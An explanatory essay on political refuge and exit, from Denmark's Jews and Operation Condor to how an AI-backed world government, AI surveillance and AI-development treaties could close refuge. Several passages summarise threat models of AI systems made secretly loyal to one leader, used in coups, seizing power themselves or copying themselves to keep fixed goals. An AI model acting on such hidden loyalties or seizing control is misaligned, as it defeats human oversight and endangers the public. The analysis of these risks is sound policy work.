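Without Sweden, nearly 8,000 people would have had to hide in Denmark for a year and a half. Some could have, since about 130 children stayed behind with foster families when their parents fled. But in Berlin only about one in four of the Jews who went into hiding survived. Best would also have had nowhere to drive the Jews to. His policy of letting them go saved thousands of lives, but only because a country outside German control would take them.

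### Communist states guard one another's borders

After the Berlin Wall went up, some East Germans tried to escape by going on holiday to Bulgaria and crossing the border there. They had heard that this was easier, but the border was heavily guarded. Bulgarian soldiers got extra leave for stopping an escape and punishment duty if they shot and missed.

The historian Christopher Nehring, interviewed in DW's *'The Bulgarian border was extremely dangerous'* (2019), found that Bulgaria had asked East Germany to send security officers as early as 1958. East Germany responded only in 1962, when many more of its citizens were trying to escape through Bulgaria. The two secret police forces were working together well by the end of the 1960s, and successful escapes then fell sharply.

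At least 695 East Germans escaped through Bulgaria over the whole period, while guards foiled more than 1,500 attempts, according to The Local's *Remembering German victims of Bulgaria's Iron Curtain* (2019). ANSA's *Why East Germans took the Romania route to West Germany* (2017) reports that about 800 tried to leave through Romania and some 250 reached the West. So a little under a third succeeded on each route. Communist governments had agreed to send the people they caught back home, where they could face prison.

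The German research group Forschungskonsortium "Eiserner Vorhang" (2023) counted 58 East Germans who died trying to escape through other Eastern Bloc states. It counted 16 deaths at Bulgaria's borders, while The Local reports 21. The records are incomplete, and Nehring says officials avoided creating files about killings.

A government could enforce a neighbour's travel ban while treating its own people less harshly. From 1979 Hungarians could visit Austria without a visa, but Hungary still barred East Germans from crossing into Austria (Lüthi 2026, *The Iron Curtain*). On 21 August 1989 an East German became the last person to die crossing the border illegally. Three weeks later Hungary opened it to East Germans, and the country's partners could not close it again.

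These countries had separate governments, but the Soviet Union dominated their alliance, so they were not acting freely as equal partners. South America's dictatorships cooperated without a dominant power controlling them.

### Operation Condor

In the early 1970s South American exiles moved from country to country as armies took power. Chile's elected government sheltered Brazilians and others until the coup of September 1973. Many people then fled to Argentina, where Uruguayans were also arriving after the coup in their country that June. Argentina had become dangerous for exiles even before its army seized power in March 1976. After that, Argentina and all five of its neighbours were dictatorships.

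In November 1975 intelligence officers from Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay met in Santiago and founded Operation Condor. Brazil joined the next year. The members shared information on exiles, let one another's agents operate on their territory and planned killings in more distant countries. Uruguayan officers, with Argentine help, interrogated Uruguayan exiles in a former car repair shop in Buenos Aires, then secretly flew some of them to Uruguay.

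Even registering as a refugee became dangerous. In June 1976 armed men stole refugees' files from a Catholic aid office in Buenos Aires, and within days gunmen kidnapped and tortured about two dozen refugees.

The political scientist Francesca Lessa has built a database of attacks on South American exiles, which lists 805 victims between 1969 and 1981, including people who survived detention or torture. Nearly half were Uruguayans, and most of the attacks took place in Argentina. The database also covers several years before Condor, when governments were already helping one another informally. Much larger figures, such as 50,000 dead, cover all of the dictatorships' violence, and most of those victims had never left their own country.

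Many exiles fled again, to places such as Mexico and Sweden. They were much safer there, but no refuge was completely safe. In September 1976 Chilean agents killed Orlando Letelier, a former minister, with a car bomb in Washington.

### Russia, China and Central Asia

A treaty signed in 2001 commits Russia, China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan to work together against terrorism, separatism and extremism. It defines all three as involving violence, but its members have also accused peaceful critics of them. A 2009 treaty requires members to deny refugee status to people involved in terrorism. A peaceful critic can therefore lose the chance of asylum if the host country simply accepts an accusation of terrorism from the government she fled.

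People whom Russia wanted to send to Central Asia could once appeal to the European Court of Human Rights, which could order Russia to wait. Russia did not always obey. In 2011, after the court had told it not to return Savriddin Dzhurayev, a Tajik refugee, men seized him in Moscow and he was soon on a plane to Tajikistan, where a court sentenced him to 26 years in prison. The European court later held Russia responsible. Russia left the court's system in September 2022, so people it has tried to return since then cannot appeal to the court.

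Central Asia is also not always safe for Russians. Kazakhstan has let many of them stay since the invasion of Ukraine, but in December 2022 it deported Mikhail Zhilin, a security officer who had fled to avoid the war. A Russian court gave him six and a half years in prison. A country can therefore remain a refuge for most people while returning the few their government particularly wants.

In October 2023 Kyrgyz officers seized the Russian activist Lev Skoryakin in Bishkek, and he ended up in a Moscow jail. A court released him that December, and he fled again, to Germany.

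### The countries that stayed outside

One remaining refuge was enough to save Skoryakin, the girl in St. Catharines and most of Denmark's Jews, but only because they could get there. Sweden was a short boat trip from Denmark, but a refugee trapped in Marseille could not reach it.

Governments also closed refuges without merging into one state, but each could reverse its decision, as Hungary did. Under a global sovereign, no independent government could reopen a border.

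We can't use the death tolls to estimate what a global sovereign would do. The Nazis killed the refugees they caught in France because they were trying to murder all of Europe's Jews, and another conqueror might have let those refugees live. The Danish and Norwegian figures differ greatly even though people in both countries could flee to Sweden, so the persecutor's aims and effort mattered too.

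These cases are also better evidence about how refuge rescues people who flee than about how it restrains rulers, because they don't show whether rulers treated those who stayed any worse once fleeing became harder. Uruguay's generals, for example, were already jailing and torturing people at home before Condor began.

Even people who never escaped could benefit from the outside world. The Danish Red Cross pressed for information about the Danish prisoners in Theresienstadt, and a Danish representative visited the camp with the International Red Cross in June 1944. In April 1945 the Germans handed the surviving Danish prisoners over to the Swedish Red Cross. The Roman Empire, as Gibbon described it, came closer to having no outside world, but nobody there counted the people who fled.

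## What would be lost under one AI-backed ruler of the world?

Under a global sovereign, there would be no foreign Red Cross to ask after prisoners or take them home, as there was at Theresienstadt. AI could separately weaken the threat of leaving as a check on the ruler, because a ruler with machines to do the work has less reason to care whether people leave.

### Rescue without a destination

A fugitive with no other country to flee to could only hide. A foreign army freed the Jews hiding in Nazi Berlin, but none would come for her, so she would have to stay hidden until the regime changed, perhaps for the rest of her life.

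AI surveillance is already making cities worse places to hide. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from six countries. One of them, Sfera, lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay by showing their faces to a camera. It also draws on passport and other government records, and by 2022 it had helped the police detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters reported that police arrested them ahead of large public holidays, before any protest had begun. Some of Berlin's fugitives spent their days riding trains to avoid their neighbours, which on the Moscow metro would take them past the cameras.

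A false name also helps less if the police have a photograph. Amir (2026) reports in *Interpol uses AI to identify 126 terrorists by analyzing over 100,000 images* that Interpol matched 126 suspected fighters using 108,076 faces from terrorist propaganda. These figures don't give a success rate, since one person may appear in many pictures and others may be missing from police files. A global sovereign could put everyone's photograph in one file.

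Surveillance can also make hiding look suspicious. Lavender, an Israeli military system for choosing targets in Gaza, treated frequent changes of phone and address as signs that someone was a militant, although people fleeing a war often change both. Sania and colleagues report that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. In Xinjiang, western China, police collect medical, location and electricity records on the Uyghur minority, but use fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain.

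A ruler who doesn't mind detaining innocent people can use a very inaccurate system to find fugitives. Suppose 1,000 fugitives are hiding in a city of ten million, and the system flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 900 fugitives and about 100,000 other people. A government with independent courts could hardly arrest them all, but a despot might.

Most of this evidence concerns people who were not trying to disappear. *Man tries to disappear in a city with AI surveillance* (Edwards, 2026) describes a 2017 test in which Chinese authorities found a BBC reporter in seven minutes, but he was walking around a city whose police already had his picture. Police in India have used facial recognition to arrest people on their way to protests, according to the surveillance newsletter *The global net* (Anna, 2026). We know much less about people who stay indoors with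 help from friends, partly because those who succeed don't appear in arrest figures.

### Restraint and opposition without neighbours

A ruler of the whole world would have no other countries to compete with, so he would not have to leave a person more than she needed to survive, unless he needed her cooperation or feared a revolt. She could not move her savings abroad either.

Governments already try to limit competition over capital. The law professor Ilya Somin criticises a plan for all countries to tax multinational companies at 15 per cent or more in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. About 140 governments endorsed the plan, but he expects it to fail without a powerful authority to enforce it. A world government could enforce that rate or a much higher one. Somin regards this as a danger, but it would be a gain for the reformers in Hirschman's account,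 whose plans failed because of capital flight. Much would depend on how the government spent the money.

Opposition from outside would disappear. Giedroyc could not have edited *Kultura* near Paris if the Polish government had also ruled France, and a VPN is little use if the censor controls every server. No foreign army could remove the ruler either. The economist Bryan Caplan points out that Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany once he was dictator, and that only military defeat drove the Nazis from power. A foreign army also removed Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of the country's people in four years.

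### What officials learned by looking abroad

Caplan thinks comparison with freer countries was even more important. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is about totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of life and to change how people think. He observes that communist rule in Russia and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. Reform came later, when life was comparatively good, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. In his view, they had lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to have seen those countries firsthand.

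A regime can keep its future leaders from learning this by cutting the country off, as communist Albania did. But it then misses foreign ideas and technology, and may fall so far behind that other countries can overthrow it at little risk. A world government could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even make it safer. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states could also share the world, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, because an official who visited another state would find the same misery there. So a second country is a useful comparison only if it is better governed.

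Caplan admits there are few cases to learn from, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one. North Korea is a difficult case for his argument, since the Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years beside a much richer South Korea. People under a world government could also still make some comparisons with earlier times, which they could read about or remember, as Gibbon's Romans remembered being free. But a ruler can rewrite history books more easily than East Germany could stop its citizens from watching West German television.

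Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make a totalitarian regime last much longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the main threat to the regime came from sceptics inside the party. He worried more about brain scans that could expose those sceptics and drugs that could let a dictator live for centuries. If he is right, cameras could stop fugitives from hiding but do little to prolong the regime.

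### A ruler who no longer needs people

Under a global sovereign, people have nowhere else to go. If AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, a ruler no longer needs the people who might leave. Either change could happen without the other.

Suppose a clerk produces 100 a year and could have 50 by moving abroad, so her ruler has to let her keep at least 50 or lose her. If an AI system can do the same work for 10, he will let her keep no more than 10, so she leaves. The border is still open and she is safe abroad, but his fear of losing staff no longer protects her colleagues who can't afford the journey.

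A global sovereign without such machines would still depend on people. The clerk couldn't leave, but she could work slowly or join a strike, and soldiers could refuse to shoot the strikers. Rome's emperors also depended on people, and officers of Caligula's guard killed him.

Even dictators now need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to run the economy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) explains how AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them all. A strike would then achieve little, and the leader could replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

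The three researchers have in mind AI much more capable than any in 2025, including robots that can do physical work. They don't expect it to be loyal to one person by default, because there will be pressure to make it obey the law. But a head of state often commands the armed forces, and during a war he could insist on systems that put his orders first. He wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

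In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho imagines a country whose output and military strength no longer depend on the size of its population. Its elite would have less reason to pay for public education, or for a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. His argument depends on elites supporting other people mainly because they need them, but some rulers may care about their subjects or want to be admired.

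AI could also make refuge harder to find. Frederick William invited the Huguenots to Brandenburg partly because he needed skilled weavers. If machines had done the weaving, he might have admitted only people he pitied or shared a religion with. So even in a world of many countries, cheap AI labour could make rulers less restrained and other countries less willing to take in the people who flee them.

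### Putting numbers on permanent tyranny

In 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Clare (2024) roughly estimates the chance that someone will establish a lasting totalitarian regime in the next century or so. He puts the chance that technology, particularly AI, will make this possible at 25 per cent. If it does, he thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group will try, and then a 5 per cent chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.31 per cent, or one in 320, which Clare rounds to about one in 330.

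An earlier version multiplied 10, 3 and 1 per cent, which gives about one in 33,000. 80,000 Hours updated the article after feedback, and the estimate is now about a hundred times higher. Such a large change suggests that the numbers are mostly judgement, as Clare acknowledges by inviting readers to enter their own.

The last figure, 5 per cent, is the most relevant to exit. Clare keeps it low partly because he expects other countries to resist. Suppose it combines a 20 per cent chance of overcoming those countries with a 25 per cent chance of then holding on to power. If a world government had already removed the other countries, only the second obstacle would remain, and the overall probability would rise to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or one in 64. The split is invented, but it illustrates how a peacefully created world government could remove the greatest obstacle to a future tyrant.

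David Althaus, who criticised Clare's earlier estimate, doubts that other countries would resist so reliably. He notes in *David Althaus's Shortform* that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War. He also thinks a fanatical regime could control part of humanity's future without ruling everyone, and that the chance of this may be above 1 per cent. Such a regime could still cause immense suffering, but there would be places outside its rule that some people could reach.

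Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. If the number of countries doesn't fall during that time, his estimate drops to 0.1 per cent. If it falls to one, his estimate rises to 25 per cent. Comparing these last two estimates exaggerates how much protection neighbours give, because a totalitarian world government can hardly exist unless there is a world government first. The 25 per cent estimate is more informative, because it means that Caplan, who strongly opposes world government, thinks it would probably not end in a thousand years of totalitarian rule.

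### Could a world federation replace exit?

Defenders of world government can reply that it need not be a dictatorship. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, argues that anarchy has risks too. A world federation might let people move freely between regions that made most of their own laws. It might even make exit easier for a poor labourer whom every rich country now turns away. Somin accepts this possibility but notes that many governments restrict movement within their own territory.

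Regional borders could protect people from a bad regional government by letting them move away, as Tiebout's towns do. It is less clear that they could protect anyone from the central government. Northerners could obstruct the Fugitive Slave Act with crowds and lawyers, but a central government with AI officials and police could act without local help, so a region's refusal to cooperate would matter much less.

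Internal borders can also confine people. In the summer of 2019, Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student from one of China's Muslim minorities, scanned her identity card and face at a shopping mall in Xinjiang. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) recounts that an alarm sounded because she had left her own police precinct. She had crossed an internal border but was still within the state's reach.

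A constitution might make up for the loss of exit by dividing control of force. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup, and that AI systems follow the law. AI soldiers could then refuse illegal orders, as some human soldiers have. But someone has to write those rules into the systems and check that they stay there, whereas a refugee who has reached a safe country doesn't need her old ruler to keep obeying his constitution.

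Somin doubts that constitutional limits would last. Central governments have gained power over time in the United States, Canada and Australia, especially during crises. He asks readers to suppose that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The chance of this happening within a century is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Somin gives 37 per cent, which is the chance that democracy survives. A well-designed federation might have a lower annual risk.

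The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might prevent a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. If one country could use AI to conquer the others, a democratic authority that stopped it would protect everyone's ability to escape despotic rule. Caplan replied that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to conquer the others. Forethought is less confident, because an AI project that automated its own research might quickly get far ahead of its rivals.

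A right for regions to secede would be a more direct substitute for exit, but only if they could use it against the centre's wishes. To do that, they would probably need their own police, food, electricity and some means of defence, and a federation whose members could leave in this way would not be a global sovereign.

### Did exit ever protect most people?

Hume's peasant couldn't leave his country, and billions of people are in a similar position today. Although the world has nearly 200 countries, almost six billion people live in ones without free and fair elections, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*. A good world government might therefore do more for most of them than a right of exit they can't use.

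This is a good answer to anyone who values exit only for the people it rescues. It is less convincing against Caplan, because a peasant who will never travel can still lose something if every other country disappears. The Russians who benefited when Soviet officials lost faith in their system didn't have to emigrate, and neither did the Cambodians whom Vietnam's army freed from the Khmer Rouge.

### Ways a world ruler could still fall

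Dictators die, and their successors may think differently. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Clare thinks a dictator might prevent such changes by having AI enforce his wishes after his death. The dictator could order the AI to keep many copies of itself and correct any errors, so that its goals never changed. But he would have to get those goals right first, and he might be reluctant to test a system designed to take over when he died.

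A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI would also depend on whoever built it. Forethought describes a hypothetical project leader who makes the American army's AI secretly loyal to himself, then has its robots surround the White House. Hackers might also take control of the AI, or the AI might seize power for itself. Any of these could bring down a tyrant, but tyranny might continue under someone or something else, as the rule of emperors continued after Caligula was killed.

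In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law and that governments of every kind may lose control, with authoritarian states "just as vulnerable" as democracies. This is a theoretical argument, not a study of governments that have lost control. AI could also mislead a dictator, because people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news. A system that relied on their reports might wrongly indicate that all was well until a crisis such as a failed harvest.

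AI might also help the ruler's opponents. Caplan notes that fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain organise, although Orwell had expected technology to serve the state. But these machines also helped people learn about the outside world. Under a global sovereign, opponents could learn only from one another, and the regime might own every computer capable of running advanced AI.

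### Settlements at sea and in space

If every country came under one ruler, people might try to build a new country at sea. But a platform at sea depends heavily on nearby countries, as Sealand showed. International law gives artificial islands no territorial waters, and a ruler with a navy could ignore the law anyway. In 2019 an American and his Thai partner lived in a small floating house that they said was outside Thailand's territorial waters. The Thai government called the house a threat to Thailand's sovereignty, and its navy towed it away.

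Mars would be harder to police. A radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to get there, and good launch opportunities come only about every 26 months. Kant's view that laws weaken with distance might hold there, unless the ruler sent AI police with the settlers. But an early settlement would need medicines and spare parts from Earth, so the ruler could force it to obey by withholding them.

A Mars settlement that could feed and defend itself might first restore people's ability to compare their government with another, by broadcasting news of a different way of life. It might also broadcast for the opposition on Earth. It could rescue very few people, because the ruler would control the launch sites, and even a site run by sympathizers could not send millions to Mars. The settlers might also need a refuge of their own, because whoever controlled their air supply could threaten to cut it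 off, and they could not walk away.

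## Can havens for AI development be closed while political refuge stays open?

As long as Earth has independent countries, people can escape a government without a settlement on Mars. But a country that is free to shelter dissidents is also free to become a haven for AI development, and the most dangerous work may move there if other countries ban it.

A single open country can be enough to defeat a ban on dangerous AI development, just as it can be enough to save a fugitive. Suppose 190 countries each have a 99 per cent chance of enforcing the ban, independently of one another. The chance that they all enforce it is only about 15 per cent. If just ten countries have the equipment for the dangerous work, the chance that all ten enforce the ban is about 90 per cent, and the other 180 can make their own rules without putting anyone at risk. How hard the equipment is to get therefore matters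 a great deal.

### What a ban would have to control

A developer needs specialised chips, a data centre and people with the right skills to build an advanced AI system. Training on these chips sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the system without training it again.

Chips are the easiest of these to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems.

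Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, but that groups of fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult to find. Model weights are even harder to find because they are files that anyone can copy across a border.

The number of people who would have to be watched to enforce a ban depends on the level of expertise it covers. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts the elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

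### Watching people or inspecting buildings

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been harmless or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Among billions of people, somebody would have used one to destroy a city, and arresting the culprit afterwards would not have undone the damage.

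Bostrom concludes that surviving such an invention would take policing good enough to stop almost anyone in advance, and global governance strong enough to make every country adopt it. As an extreme illustration, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officials to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

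Bostrom's argument is conditional, since nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He acknowledges that a despot could misuse such a surveillance system. It would certainly end political refuge, because a necklace that can detect someone building a bomb can also detect someone hiding a newspaper editor.

Advanced AI differs from Bostrom's homemade bomb because it requires scarce equipment that inspectors can count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a system in which every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier and governments report where their chips are. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips in undeclared places, so they could tolerate a few missing ones and would not need to know what anyone reads or whom anyone shelters.

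### How far the proposals reach into private life

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law on AI safety. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections, which would make it harder to set up a haven. Both measures would have little effect on a programmer working at home.

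Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that goes much further. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until it can be built safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

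Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24.

The draft is stricter with researchers. It bans work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, and forbids governments to fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and inspectors could track where they work. A footnote suggests that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

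The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, could apply to AI models that people keep at home. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which is critical of the bill, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have, so a person who had downloaded a capable model might be breaking the law. The penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, puts the maximum at 20 years in prison.

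Export controls can also affect people who never leave the country. In June 2026 the US government told the AI company Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to foreigners, including those living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. As in the earlier dispute over encryption exports, the rule depended on who was using the technology as well as where.

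### Cheaper AI and open weights

Inspecting data centres protects privacy only as long as dangerous AI requires a data centre. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Its example is the cost of answering test questions, so training may not be getting cheaper at the same rate. Scher and colleagues use a slower rate for training, with the calculations needed for a given level of ability falling threefold a year.

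Even at this slower rate, a system that takes 10^24 calculations to train today would, in a little over four years, take only 10^22. The 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in a week instead of two years. The inspectors could lower their limits, but eventually they would have to inspect ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

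This is why the proposal would restrict research. If nobody finds better training methods, the limits on chips can stay where they are and inspectors can leave home computers alone. But enforcing the research ban means watching researchers. Counting chips is therefore a good answer to Bostrom for a few years, but after that it works only if governments also watch thousands of specialists. That is still a great improvement on making everyone on Earth wear Bostrom's surveillance necklace.

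Published weights are a more immediate problem. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that it had promised to make freely available. British and American government testers found that it could break through the whole of a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. Once people have copied weights like these, no treaty can undo their release.

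Chip limits would still make such a model harder to use. If each weight took half a byte, Kimi K3 would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the 1,280 gigabytes on 16 H100s. Smaller open models would fit easily. The draft treaty accepts that people will go on using models whose weights are already public, and is meant only to prevent them from doing much further training.

That may no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. But in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If existing models can help to build more dangerous ones, inspectors may need to know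 what people are using their chips for, which is more intrusive than counting the chips.

### Earlier attempts to separate the dangerous from the dissident

Extradition law has faced a similar problem for nearly two centuries. Belgium banned extradition for political offences in 1833, and many other countries adopted this exception. But in 1854 conspirators tried to blow up a train carrying the French emperor Napoleon III, and two years later Belgium ruled that killing a head of state did not count as a political offence.

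English judges tried to draw the line by asking whether the act was part of a political struggle. They refused to return a man who had shot an official during a Swiss uprising in 1890. In 1894 they returned a French anarchist accused of bombing a Paris café, partly because anarchists opposed every government rather than trying to replace one with another.

A European treaty of 1977 took a more useful approach. Under it, crimes such as hijacking a plane no longer counted as political offences, so a hijacker could not escape trial by citing a cause. But a country could still refuse to return someone, such as a dissident falsely accused of hijacking, if it had substantial grounds for believing that the real purpose of the request was to punish her for her opinions.

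Nuclear inspection is a more encouraging precedent because it mostly tracks materials and equipment. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras. A country can run a reactor without having to hand over dissidents from other countries. But the system has failed to stop some countries, including North Korea, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb.

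People can also take nuclear knowledge with them when they leave a country. The engineer A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 with designs for uranium centrifuges, which helped Pakistan build a bomb, and he later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments tried to prevent similar transfers by giving its weapons scientists peaceful work. The United States also offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Admitting an expert with dangerous knowledge can make everyone safer if it separates him from a dangerous project.

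Financial rules made for a narrow purpose can be put to wider use. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, called on countries to stop terrorists from abusing charities. Some governments used this to justify restricting groups that criticised them. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law whose title was about financing weapons of mass destruction, but which also let the interior minister suspend staff of civic groups who were on trial for terrorism. Turkish prosecutors had already brought terrorism charges against human rights campaigners, including a former chair of Amnesty International's Turkish branch.

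FATF later told governments to focus on charities at real risk and to avoid disrupting the rest. But it could not easily undo laws that governments had passed and found useful.

### A researcher asks for asylum

Suppose an AI researcher gives a journalist proof that her government uses AI to track protesters. She flees abroad, and the government demands her extradition on charges of illegal AI development. It says she trained a forbidden system on 200 hidden H100s, and also cites a paper she published on cheaper training methods. She says the charges are revenge for the leak.

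A narrow treaty would ban only hidden data centres and large unapproved training runs. Her paper would be irrelevant, but the chips would matter because 200 H100s could reach the draft treaty's upper limit in about two months. Inspectors could look for the chips, sales records and signs of heavy electricity use. If they found nothing, the host country could refuse to return her, and the false charge would support her claim that she faces persecution.

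If the inspectors found the chips, they could shut them down at once, wherever she was. The host country could then put her on trial itself. This would be safer for her than sending her back, because even if the law she broke was reasonable, her government might punish her much more harshly for embarrassing it.

A broad treaty that also banned research would make her case much harder. Her government would not have to lie about chips, because she could hardly deny writing a paper with her name on it. If the government charged only her when 50 other researchers had published similar work, that would suggest a political motive. But the host country would need to know about the other 50, and her government would have no reason to help it find them.

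The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers who report violations or other activities that seriously threaten human survival. A report of her government's secret data centre would qualify, but her leak about protesters probably would not, so she would have to rely on ordinary refugee law. She might lose that protection too if governments followed the suggestion in the footnote, because the Refugee Convention excludes people when there are serious reasons to think they have committed a crime against humanity. The separate ban on returning people to torture would still apply, but it would not prevent her return to an ordinary prison sentence.

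### What the safeguards would cost

The main safeguard is to act against machines quickly without rushing decisions about people. A host country can switch off a suspicious data centre today and take two years to decide whether its owner deserves asylum. The delay does little to weaken enforcement if she can't continue her work without the data centre. But if her knowledge is the danger, she could advise another laboratory while she waits. The host could bar her from advanced AI work until it decides, which would restrict her freedom without endangering her life.

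Requiring independent evidence before returning anyone would also protect exiles from false charges like those some governments have sent through Interpol. But some guilty people would go free, because a suspect's government might have learned about a real project from a spy it couldn't reveal. Trying suspects in the host country could also let guilty people go free, because the witnesses and computers may be abroad and the suspect's government may refuse to cooperate. A clause like the one in the 1977 treaty would let some offenders stay if they had also criticised their governments.

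Limiting the crime to chips and training runs would protect someone who had only written a paper. But it would also allow research that makes chip limits obsolete, so of the possible safeguards it would weaken the controls most in the long run. A compromise would be to ban a short, published list of methods and punish only work done after a method was listed. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. Without a rule against punishing earlier work, a researcher could suddenly become a criminal for something that was legal when they did it. But that rule would also let someone legally publish a dangerous discovery before anyone thought to ban it.

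Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty, but they think a race to superintelligence is more likely to produce a dictatorship, because it might leave only one to ten people in control of the technology. That is a good reason to prefer their treaty to an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't justify leaving out protections for people whom governments falsely accuse.

The treaty could also threaten refuge without mentioning refugees. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body, which must approve every transfer of AI chips. The draft presumes that transfers between members will go ahead. Even so, China might hint to a small country that its next shipment would go more smoothly if it returned a Uyghur activist. A rule that members could lose chips only for breaking the treaty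 would help, but hints are hard to prove. Adding more countries to the council would not remove China's veto and would slow urgent decisions.

A country could refuse to join, or leave with 12 months' notice, but would not escape the ban. A departing member would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. If any country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort. The draft forbids them to use this as an excuse to overthrow its government or permanently occupy its territory, so in principle the country could lose its data centres and still decide for itself whom to shelter.
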